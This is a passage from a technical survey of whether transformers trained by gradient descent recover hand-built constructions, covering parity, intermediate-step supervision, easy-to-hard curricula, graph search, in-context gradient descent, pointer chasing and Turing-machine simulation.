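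A real network's errors aren't independent, and sharing one layer across all the steps should make the problem milder. A 2-bit string needs only one step, so the loss on such strings depends directly on the step that longer strings repeat. But in Shaw and colleagues' 40-layer network, even for two bits, the other 39 passes had to preserve the result of the one useful step. Fan and colleagues' looped networks, which did learn a reusable step, made only as many passes as there were bits.

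An experiment with images shows that the problem can appear with only a few steps. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) used small generated images that each contained one line, sloping up or down. Each example consisted of $k$ images, and the network had to determine whether the number of downward lines was odd or even. One part of the network scored each image, and a second part combined the scores.

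With only the final answer as a target, training worked for one or two images but failed completely for three, after 20,000 steps. When the researchers added a loss for the slope of each line, the network learned the task within 2,500 steps for every $k$ they tried. They also compared the useful part of the gradient with its random variation between examples. With three or more images, the useful part was so small that noise could hide it completely. They therefore attribute the failure to uninformative gradients rather than local minima.

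The network in this experiment had to learn to classify each image and to combine the results. ALTA's networks received the bits directly, so they did not have to learn to classify images.

### Parity over a hidden subset

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also proved a bound on how much information a gradient can contain about an unknown target. Their main example is parity over a hidden subset of bits. The network has to learn whether the number of 1s in a fixed, randomly chosen subset of the $d$ positions is odd or even. Each of the $2^d$ possible subsets gives a different candidate target.

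The parities of any two different sets of bits are uncorrelated on random strings. For instance, the parity of bits 1 and 2 matches the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 when bit 3 is 0 and differs from it when bit 3 is 1. The two agree exactly half the time, so a network that outputs the parity of only two of the three relevant bits does no better than guessing.

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of candidates and $F_h(w)$ the average loss at weights $w$ when the target is $h$. The theorem limits how much the gradient varies from one candidate to another:

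$$\mathbb{E}_h \big\lVert \nabla F_h(w) - \mathbb{E}_{h'} \nabla F_{h'}(w) \big\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{G(w)^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

where $G(w)$ measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights.

The reason is easiest to see for squared error. The target affects the gradient only through its correlation with the output's derivative with respect to each weight. For any given weights, that derivative is a fixed function of the input. It can't correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated targets, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to no more than its own average square. With a billion candidate targets, the average squared correlation is at most a billionth of that limit.

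At 30 bits there are just over a billion candidates, so the gradients for different targets typically differ from their average by at most about 1/33,000 of $G(w)$. The bound holds for any architecture, so a larger network doesn't help unless it makes $G(w)$ enormous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network that could represent every candidate, and at around 30 bits it did no better than guessing.

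The bound applies to exact averages over all inputs, but practical training computes gradients from samples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the argument therefore doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent can't learn parity. A suitable algorithm can reconstruct the hidden subset from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Formal impossibility proofs avoid this by giving the learner slightly wrong gradients. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that one such proof works only if an adversary chooses the errors in certain ways.

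The argument has a more basic problem in ALTA's case, because ALTA's parity task covers every bit of the string and so has just one candidate. With $|\mathcal{H}| = 1$, the bound is $G(w)^2$ and rules out nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that parity isn't hard in their sense when the subset is known in advance, and that a suitable recurrent network can solve the full-string version. ALTA's trained networks also scored 100% on strings of up to 20 bits, so their gradients clearly carried enough information to fit the training set. The theorem doesn't explain why they missed the sequential program.

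### Parity of the whole string

Parity of the whole string can still be hard for gradient descent, depending on the starting weights. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) studied this task for fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If each weight into the hidden layer starts randomly at +1 or −1, the network learns the task perfectly in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of bits $d$. If these weights are instead drawn from a Gaussian, a much more usual choice, the network does no better than guessing unless training takes exponentially long.

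A small example shows why whole-number weights help. Write the bits as +1 and −1, so that the parity is their product, and take a hidden unit with four inputs and every weight equal to 1. The sum of its inputs is 4 for one string and 2 for four strings. For the other eleven it is 0 or negative, so the unit outputs 0. The parity is +1 when the sum is 4 and −1 when it is 2, so the average product of the unit's output and the parity is

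$$\frac{1 \cdot 4 - 4 \cdot 2}{16} = -\frac{1}{4}$$

Changing some of the weights to −1 can change the sign of this number but not its size. Every hidden unit therefore starts out correlated with the answer, and the correlation shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the strings get longer. With on the order of $d^4$ hidden units, one gradient step on the output weights adds up these correlations and gets every string right.

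Gaussian weights destroy this pattern. If one bit has a weight of 0.3 and another has −1.2, the possible sums no longer lie on an evenly spaced grid where neighbouring values have opposite parities. The correlation with the answer then becomes exponentially small.

The negative result assumes noisy gradient descent on the full input distribution and a simple loss, the negative of the product of the output and the correct answer. Abbe and colleagues also ran experiments outside these assumptions, training a deeper network on 50-bit strings with the more common hinge loss and small batches. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 to the ±1 start, the network still learned somewhat at 50 bits, but not on longer strings. Starting from a random mix of −2, −1, 1 and 2 also failed, so success depends on all the initial weights having the same absolute value.

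These results can't directly explain ALTA's failure, because they describe networks that don't learn parity at all, and ALTA's networks learned it up to 20 bits. But they suggest why those networks may have learned something closer to a counter. A transformer whose attention weights start out small averages all the bits, which gives the proportion of 1s, much like a hidden unit whose weights are all 1. It therefore has the information needed for counting from the start, whereas a sequential program needs attention that picks out one neighbour.

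Counting may also avoid most of the credit problem. Once a network has some measure of the count, learning that 3 is odd lowers the loss on every string with three 1s, even if the network is still wrong about all other counts. Learning part of the sequential program barely lowers the loss on long strings. This is a plausible explanation of what happened, though Abbe and colleagues' theorems don't cover attention, and Shaw and colleagues didn't track how their networks changed internally during training.

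### Rewarding each step

If the final loss doesn't reward individual steps, the obvious remedy is to reward them separately. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that this can make an otherwise infeasible task learnable. The task is to compute the parity of a hidden half of the input bits. With 32 bits, the hidden half has 16, and the training sequence lists the parities of eight pairs, then four groups of four, two groups of eight and finally all 16 bits.

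With the intermediate labels, each label depends on only 2 earlier values, compared with 16 without them. In their theorem, the number of training steps grows polynomially with sequence length but exponentially with the number of values each label depends on. During training, the network receives the correct earlier results even when its own predictions were wrong, a method called teacher forcing. At test time it has to use its own results, but the accumulated error is limited. If each of the 15 predictions has an error rate of 0.1%, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

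The same theorem covers every function computable in polynomial time, provided that the labels include the output of every gate in a logic circuit that computes the function. It applies to a simple recurrent network that is wide enough, when only the weights connecting one time step to the next are trained. Wies and colleagues also tested the parity task on a transformer the size of BERT-base. With 32-bit inputs, the transformer learned nothing in more than 2 million training steps without the intermediate labels, but learned the task easily with them.

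Part of this benefit comes from narrowing down the hidden subset. There are about 601 million ways to choose 16 of 32 bits, but only 496 ways to choose the two bits that determine the first label. ALTA's parity task uses the full string, so there is no subset to find, and the gap between training with and without labels should be smaller there than in these results.

Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer that writes out the partial parities one by one. With teacher forcing, a single gradient update is enough to learn any hidden subset. Without teacher forcing, the number of updates needed grows logarithmically, and the network also needs extra data to check its intermediate results.

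In Kim and Suzuki's model, training only has to find which two positions to attend to at each step. Attention depends only on positions, and the value matrix and feedforward layer are fixed. The feedforward layer maps an average of 1 or −1 to 1 and an average of 0 to −1, so it converts the average of two bits into their product.

It is possible to work out why one update can do this. Suppose the first label is $x_a x_b$, and the network starts by attending equally to $M$ input bits, whose average is $z$. To leading order, and apart from terms that are the same for every position, the gradient increases the attention on position $j$ in proportion to

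$$\mathbb{E}\big[x_a x_b \cdot x_j z\big] = \begin{cases} 1/M & \text{if } j = a \text{ or } j = b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Only the two relevant positions get the extra attention, and a large enough step puts almost all the attention on them. If the label were the product of 16 bits, the same expression would be 0 for every position, leaving only far weaker terms in the gradient.

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) studies parity of the whole string, the same function as in ALTA. It proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to compute parity by writing out intermediate steps, again with teacher forcing. In another version, the transformer first learns a simpler task, "even pairs", which is equivalent to checking whether a string's first and last symbols match. Applying the trained network repeatedly to its own results then gives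 the parity without further training.

These proofs fit well with ALTA's success on traces from Sequential (Relative), where every step also had its own target. But the proofs are about networks that run the steps by reading or writing one symbol at a time. A transformer that runs the steps in its layers, as the compiled program does, also has to learn to pass each result to the next layer in a form that layer can use.

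### Mixing easy and hard problems

Intermediate labels require someone to know the program's steps. Easier examples of the same task may be enough instead, as Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved for a task that applies many functions in succession. Each function is a permutation, which rearranges $N$ items. The input supplies $k$ permutations $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$ and a starting item $x$, and the network has to compute

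$$f(\sigma, x) = (\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x)$$

The $\pi_i$ are fixed permutations that never appear in the input, so the network has to store them in its weights. They stand for background knowledge. For example, a reader who is told that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday needs to know that quarterbacks play football to work out when John plays.

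A transformer doesn't have to apply the functions one at a time. In Wang and colleagues' construction, the first layer computes every hop, meaning one $\pi_i$ followed by one $\sigma_i$. The second layer joins neighbouring hops into pairs, and the third joins the pairs into fours, so five layers are enough for 16 hops.

Learning this from $k$-hop examples alone is hard. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound for statistical query learners, which receive only approximate averages over the data and are a common model of gradient descent. Such a learner needs either a number of queries or a level of precision that grows exponentially with $k$, even though a number of examples roughly proportional to $Nk$ would in principle be enough to determine the function. As with hidden parities, a partial solution is uncorrelated with the right answer.

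Examples with fewer hops remove the obstacle. If training proceeds in stages with 1, 2, 4 and more hops, the transformer learns the full task from on the order of $k^4N^6$ examples, which is polynomial in $N$ and $k$. Training on a mixture of all these lengths also works. Until a layer has learned something, its attention is uniform and the layers after it get almost no gradient, so the layers learn one after another, as they would with staged training.

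The proof depends on a model that already has much of the solution built in. The model has only attention layers. Its value matrices are fixed, its embeddings keep each intermediate result in a separate block, and its attention weights start at exactly zero. It also reads the answer for each number of hops directly from the layer that should compute it, so the 1-hop examples train the first layer without interference from the others. A small experiment with a standard transformer suggests that not all of this is necessary. The transformer learned nothing useful when trained only on 4-hop examples, but it learned the 4-hop task when the training set also included 1-hop and 2-hop examples.

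ALTA's parity data also mix easy and hard examples, since short strings need fewer steps, but the 40-layer network didn't learn the sequential program. One difference is that it reads every answer from the last layer, as does the standard transformer in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The more important difference may be that short parity strings don't require the step that long ones need. A network can solve them by counting and then extend its table as the counts get larger, so the easy examples can lead it to the counter as well as to the sequential program. Wang and colleagues' networks learned to combine hops in parallel, so a curriculum can make a composed function learnable without producing a step-by-step program.

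### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that training finds parallel algorithms more easily than sequential ones. Their hypothesis, which they call preliminary, is that gradient descent works best for algorithms in NC. NC is the class of problems that many processors working together can solve in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size.

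The test used two ways of exploring a graph. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of the starting node, then all their unvisited neighbours, and so on, so it can process many nodes at once. Depth-first search follows a single path until it gets stuck, then goes back to the last node with an unexplored neighbour. Where it goes next depends on everything it has already visited, and computer scientists suspect no fast parallel version exists.

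Saldyt and Kambhampati trained graph attention networks on CLRS, a benchmark of textbook algorithms that includes a trace of each run. They trained on graphs of up to 16 nodes and tested on larger ones. The table gives average accuracies and, where they also trained the third algorithm, the results for Bellman-Ford.

| Training | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Bellman-Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard traces | 94.8% | 11.8% | 86.6% |
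| Altered traces | 92.9% | 11.7% | Not tested |
| No traces | 98.7% | 16.5% | 90.1% |

The altered traces were a check on two other explanations. Depth-first traces are longer, so Saldyt and Kambhampati rewrote the breadth-first traces to add one neighbour at a time. Accuracy fell by only two points, less than the standard deviation between runs. Depth-first traces also record more information, including a stack and the times of each visit. Reducing them to each node's path back and whether the search had visited it made no difference.

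Long traces alone therefore don't explain the gap. But the rewritten breadth-first traces didn't make the task sequential, since a network could still find the answer by exploring all the neighbours at once. The shorter depth-first traces may not be easier to learn from either, because they leave out the stack that records where the search should continue.

Other differences between the two searches could matter as much as parallelism. To run depth-first search, a graph attention network has to leave almost all of its nodes unchanged at every step and represent a stack that belongs to the whole graph rather than to any one node. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from training and how much from an architecture that suits the task poorly, because there is no compiled depth-first network to compare with.

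They cite ALTA in support of the hypothesis, placing the counting program in NC and the sequential one among the inherently sequential algorithms. But these terms classify problems, not the programs that solve them. Parity is in NC because pairs of bits can be combined at the same time, then pairs of pairs, and so on. In a transformer, each position could first combine its bit with the one to its left, then combine the result with the one two places to the left, then four, eight and 16. After five layers, the last position would hold the parity of up to 32 bits.

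Strings of 17 to 20 bits already need all five layers, so a network that learned this program from ALTA's training set could also handle strings of 21 to 32 bits. Shaw and colleagues' 8-layer network with separate weights and relative positions had enough layers, if its attention could pick out a position 16 places away, but it got only 60% on strings longer than 20 bits. This program is parallel, so a general preference for parallel algorithms doesn't explain why the network didn't learn it.

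The last row of the table is evidence against traces as a general remedy. Leaving them out didn't hurt performance on any of the three algorithms, and depth-first search remained far below the others with or without them. Traces may even have done harm, but the evidence for that is weaker because the standard averages for breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford include runs with different settings, some of which lowered the scores. The networks trained on traces predicted them well only in the early steps, and following the trace more closely wasn't reliably associated with better answers. An extra target can therefore add to the loss without making the network compute its answer in the intended way.

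These networks used traces very differently from ALTA, where Shaw and colleagues trained only an MLP and always gave it correct inputs. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained the whole network with teacher forcing off, so it worked from its own predicted trace values, and an early mistake changed the input to every later step. Wies and colleagues' theorem and Kim and Suzuki's one-update result both depend on preventing such mistakes from affecting later inputs during training.

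The depth-first result is also consistent with Wies and colleagues' theorem because the theorem applies only to test inputs of the same size as the training inputs. It covers depth-first search, which runs in polynomial time, but Saldyt and Kambhampati found that their network got about 99% right on graphs of the sizes it had trained on and 11.8% on larger graphs. They didn't check whether graphs of up to 16 nodes use every part of a depth-first program that larger graphs need. ALTA's traces from Sum + Modulo failed on longer strings because they lacked such coverage.

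## Constructions that training does find

Training from random weights sometimes reaches a solution that researchers had already written down. The best-studied example comes from in-context learning, where a network picks up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The input lists pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow an unknown linear rule $y = w \cdot x$, then a new $x$ without its $y$. One way to predict the missing $y$ is to fit $w$ to the listed pairs by gradient descent. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) wrote down weights for an attention layer that performs one step of this fit, then found that ordinary training produces them. Gradient descent thus trains the layer's weights, and the trained layer performs a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input.

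### One step of gradient descent in one layer

If the fit starts from $w = 0$ and takes one step with learning rate $\eta$ on $N$ examples, its prediction for the new input is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$$

This already looks like attention. The product $x_i \cdot x$ compares a key with a query, and $y_i$ is the value that the head collects. Softmax would distort the products, so von Oswald and colleagues removed it, which gives linear attention. Each token holds an $x$ and a $y$, and the construction is

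$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

where $P$ writes the head's result back into the token. The layer puts $-\hat{y}$ in the empty $y$ slot of the last token, and a final change of sign gives the prediction.

Suppose the examples are $x_1 = (1, 0)$ with $y_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$ with $y_2 = 2$, and the new input is $(1, 1)$, for which the correct answer is 5. With $\eta = 1$ the layer predicts $\tfrac{1}{2}(3 + 2) = 2.5$, because one step covers only half the distance. A learning rate of 2 would give the exact answer here, but no single rate is exact for every set of examples.

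Von Oswald and colleagues trained the layer from small random weights. Each training input had ten examples of a new linear rule, with ten dimensions each, and the loss was the squared error of the last prediction. The layer's output depends only on the products $W_K^T W_Q$ and $P W_V$, and it stays the same if one is multiplied by a constant and the other is divided by it. After they corrected for this constant, the trained matrices looked the same as the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a network with the same loss as both originals, which would be unlikely if the two worked differently. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained and constructed layers got worse in the same way.

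This meets the strictest standard, which requires the same weights up to symmetry. The match broke down with a very small fixed set of tasks but was almost perfect with more than 2,048. From some random starts, the loss barely moved for a long time before it suddenly dropped, but this problem disappeared when the layer had two heads.

Later theory explains much of this success. For normally distributed inputs, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, showed that the loss depends only on how far the layer's implied $w$ is from the result of one gradient step. A one-layer linear network is therefore at the global minimum exactly when it performs that step, so no other solution fits the data equally well, unlike in the case of the sequential parity program. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with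 Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) reports that Ruiqi Zhang, Spencer Frei and Peter Bartlett then proved that gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches this minimum from suitable starting weights.

### Deeper networks and softmax

Stacking $K$ of these layers gives $K$ steps of gradient descent, but training didn't find that construction. The trained deep networks had a lower loss than $K$ plain steps, so they had to be doing something else. Von Oswald and colleagues worked out a variant, GD++, in which each layer also changes the inputs:

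$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^T)\, x_j$$

Here $X$ holds all the example inputs as columns, and $\gamma$ is a small constant. The change shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, so a single learning rate suits all directions better.

A network that applied one shared layer twice matched GD++ in its weights and passed the averaging test. The outputs of a network with five separate layers matched those of GD++ almost perfectly after the researchers tuned a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for every layer, but averaging the weights raised the loss. GD++ is also a weaker test than the one-step construction, because the researchers developed it after the trained networks had outperformed their first proposal.

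Making the layer more like an ordinary transformer also weakened the match. A single softmax head couldn't reach the loss of one step of gradient descent. Two softmax heads came much closer, and their key-query matrices had unwanted entries of opposite sign that nearly cancelled. Layer normalization worsened both the loss and the match.

### Several steps, written out

Huang and colleagues asked for more than a prediction: the network has to output the hidden $w$ itself. It writes a first guess, appends it to the input, reads everything again and writes a better one. Each token has four blocks, for $x$, $y$, a guess at $w$ and the number 1. Examples fill the first two blocks and guesses the last two. With all $n$ examples and the guesses so far as the columns of $Z$, the layer computes

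$$f(Z) = Z + VZ \cdot \frac{Z^T W Z}{n}$$

Both $V$ and $W$ are four-by-four grids of blocks, and the construction sets every block to zero except three:

$$V_{31} = -\eta I, \qquad W_{13} = I, \qquad w_{24} = -1$$

The subscripts give the block's row and column, so $V_{31}$ reads a token's $x$ block and writes to the $w$ block.

When the latest guess is $w_i$, the matrix $W$ gives example $j$ the attention score $x_j \cdot w_i - y_j$, which is the guess's error on that example. $V$ multiplies each error by $-\eta x_j$ and writes the result into the $w$ block. The sum of these results over the examples is exactly one gradient step. Earlier guesses get a score of 0, so they add nothing to the sum. In the two-example case with $\eta = 1$, the guesses are (1.5, 1), then (2.25, 1.5), then (2.625, 1.75), each halving the distance to the true $w = (3, 2)$.

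Without written steps, the best that the same layer can do is one gradient step, with $\eta = n/(n+d+1)$ for inputs of $d$ dimensions. The error formula of Huang and colleagues then simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{remaining error}}{\text{starting error}} = \frac{d+1}{n+d+1}$$

In their experiment, $d = 10$ and $n = 20$, so this is 11/31, or about 35%. No weights do better, so training cannot lower it. With 10 written steps, the trained network's error came close to zero, and it kept falling as the number of steps rose to 40.

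The researchers trained on correct sequences of guesses, so every step had its own target and started from the correct previous guess. From random weights, after 750 iterations, everything in $V$ and $W$ was close to zero except the three parts that the construction uses:

$$W_{13} = \alpha I, \qquad w_{24} = -\alpha, \qquad V_{31} = -\frac{\eta}{\alpha} I$$

The sign of the constant $\alpha$ depended on the random start, but $\alpha$ cancels in the product. The weights therefore match the construction again, this time for an algorithm that runs for many steps.

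The accompanying convergence proof assumes an easier initialization, with all the unused blocks set to zero, $w_{24}$ fixed at −1, and the other two blocks given matching symmetric forms with the right signs. Training then only has to find the right numbers for a structure that is already there. The experiment provides the evidence that training also finds the structure.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the trained network can take more steps than it was trained on and can handle inputs with a moderately different spread. Each step of gradient descent measures the error again on the original examples, so later steps correct a slightly wrong guess, whereas the sequential parity program has no way to correct a wrong bit.

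### Following a chain of pointers

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task that looks inherently sequential. For each position in a string of letters, the network must output the letter reached after $k$ hops. One hop goes back to the last earlier occurrence of the same letter, then one place to the right. In "baebcabebdea", the last "a" before the final one is followed by "b", so one hop from the final "a" reaches that "b". The previous "b" is followed by "c", so a second hop reaches "c".

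Their construction needs only $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers with one head each. In the first layer, every position looks up the letter to its left. The second layer uses this to find the first hop. Each later layer doubles the number of hops. For example, a position that stores where four hops lead can look there and read where four more lead, which makes eight. Sanford and colleagues also show that networks of limited width can't solve the task with substantially fewer layers if a well-known conjecture about parallel computing is true.

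Sanford and colleagues trained ordinary softmax transformers with two to six layers on 100-character strings over a four-letter alphabet, each paired with a value of $k$ between 0 and 16. Three layers were enough for 2 hops, four for 4, five for 8 and six for 16. They take this as agreement with their formula. Strictly, the formula allows up to 7 hops with four layers, so the trained networks match it at powers of two but need more layers than it predicts in between.

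The researchers compared internal steps by measuring how closely each head's attention followed a jump of a given number of hops. In the six-layer network, one head in the first layer attended to the previous position and one in the second layer followed a single hop, both as in the construction. Heads in layers 3, 4 and 6 followed 1, 2 and 8 hops, while the construction's heads in those layers follow 2, 4 and 16. The network may still be using the same doubling idea, since a position that looks 8 hops back can read a result that already covers 8 more. The internal steps are of the same kind as the construction's but don't match it layer by layer, and nobody compared the weights. The researchers also didn't swap values inside the network to check that it relies on these jumps.

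Networks can also get partly correct answers in other ways. With 16 hops, a four-layer network still got 39% of the letters right, compared with 25% for guessing among four. Doubling the number of heads and the width helped about as much as adding a layer. Training and test strings had the same length, so the experiment didn't test whether the learned procedure works on longer ones.

When Sanford and colleagues trained networks on only 1,000 strings, none learned doubling, but the six-layer network did fairly well on 3 hops. Its heads in layers 4, 5 and 6 each appeared to follow a single hop. Training found a very short sequential program, which takes the hops one at a time, rather than the faster doubling construction.

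### The Turing-machine claim

Coppola (2026) makes a much broader claim in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*. The paper constructs weights that simulate any Turing machine and reports a computer-checked proof that they work. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one cell at a time, and an internal state. A fixed table determines what the head writes, where it moves and which state the machine enters next.

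Coppola then trained two-layer transformers from random weights to predict the result of a single step of five small machines. Each machine performs one operation: adding 1 to a binary number, subtracting 1, flipping every bit, shifting left or shifting right. All five networks reached 100% validation accuracy within four passes through the data, and Coppola concludes that the construction "is what gradient descent finds given a clean training signal".

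Predicting one step of a machine is a much smaller task than predicting its whole run. A textbook machine for adding 1 starts at the last digit, turns 1s into 0s as it moves left, and stops after turning a 0 or a blank into a 1. Starting from 1011, it produces 1010, then 1000, then 1100. To predict one step, the network only has to handle three cases, where the current cell holds a 1, a 0 or a blank, and copy every other cell unchanged. Each training example directly gives the right answer for one case. This is close to ALTA's trace supervision, except that Coppola also trained the attention.

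A network that learned the whole run from the first and last tapes would have to discover the intermediate tapes and work out when to stop, with a loss that barely improves when it gets one step right. Running a learned step repeatedly is also a harder test than predicting it once, and Coppola reports no such runs. A network that made no errors on 1,000 validation examples could still have a true error rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, it would complete 1,000 steps without an error only about 5% of the time.

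Even a perfect step wouldn't show that the network had found the constructed weights, since Sun and Toneva's networks showed that high accuracy can't settle that question. In the construction, many matrices have a single nonzero entry, which picks out one dimension for a lookup. Coppola doesn't compare these matrices with the trained ones, or the trained attention patterns with the intended lookups. The networks' size is also unclear. Coppola gives about 4,000 parameters, but in a standard encoder with two layers and 32 dimensions, the attention matrices alone have 8,192.

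Coppola is more careful about another experiment in the same paper, in which a network learned to combine pieces of evidence by belief propagation, a method for computing probabilities on a graph. Its answers matched the exact ones to about three decimal places. He has a theorem that a network with sigmoid activations must have the constructed weights if its answers are exact, but he trained this one with ReLUs, and he accepts that its internal values needn't be those of the construction. The same caution applies to the Turing machines.

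### What the successes share

The successes have some features in common, though fewer than one might expect.

| Construction | Layers | Signal for each step | Attention | What matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1 | There is only one step | Linear | Weights, up to scale |
| Gradient steps in separate layers | 5 | No | Linear | Outputs, for a revised algorithm |
| Gradient steps written out | 1, reused | Yes | Linear | Weights, up to scale |
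| Pointer chain | 2 to 6 | Through examples with fewer hops | Near-binary | Internal steps, roughly |
| Turing machines | 2 | Yes | Not reported | Outputs of single steps |

All these networks are shallow, but training has also failed with many shallow networks. Chiang and Cholak's parity construction has two layers, and they never managed to train a network to find it. Bai and colleagues' two-layer multiplication network stalled on the middle digits. Fan and colleagues showed with looped networks that a long computation isn't always an obstacle.

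Training with a signal for each step has worked better. The mixture of hop counts in the pointer task provides such a signal, much as the easy examples in the curriculum theorems do. But the signal isn't sufficient, since Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks had full traces of depth-first search and still failed on larger graphs. It also isn't always necessary. Khashayar Gatmiry and colleagues studied a looped linear transformer trained only on its final prediction, and Huang and colleagues prove that such a network can learn many steps of gradient descent if training adjusts just one of its matrices.

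This is probably because each gradient step improves the answer by itself. In the two-example case, the first step halves the error and the second halves it again, so each step lowers the loss, unlike in sequential parity. But partial credit doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, since the multiplication network received credit for every correct digit and still stalled.

Of the possible explanations for why training finds some constructions, smooth attention fits the evidence worst. Linear attention has no softmax to saturate, which may well make the regression tasks easier to learn. But in the pointer task, the successful heads put nearly all their weight on one position, while the deeper heads in failing networks spread theirs over several. Von Oswald and colleagues needed softmax when $x_i$ and $y_i$ came in separate tokens, because they couldn't train a two-layer network with linear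 attention alone to combine them in its first layer. Training also did not find Chiang and Cholak's parity network, even though that network spreads its attention smoothly over the whole string.

The one-step construction is also the best that its layer can do, but a better score doesn't guarantee that training will find a construction either. Training didn't find the hand-built BERT of Zhang and colleagues or, under the description-length objective, the compiled parity weights, although both scored better than the networks it did find.
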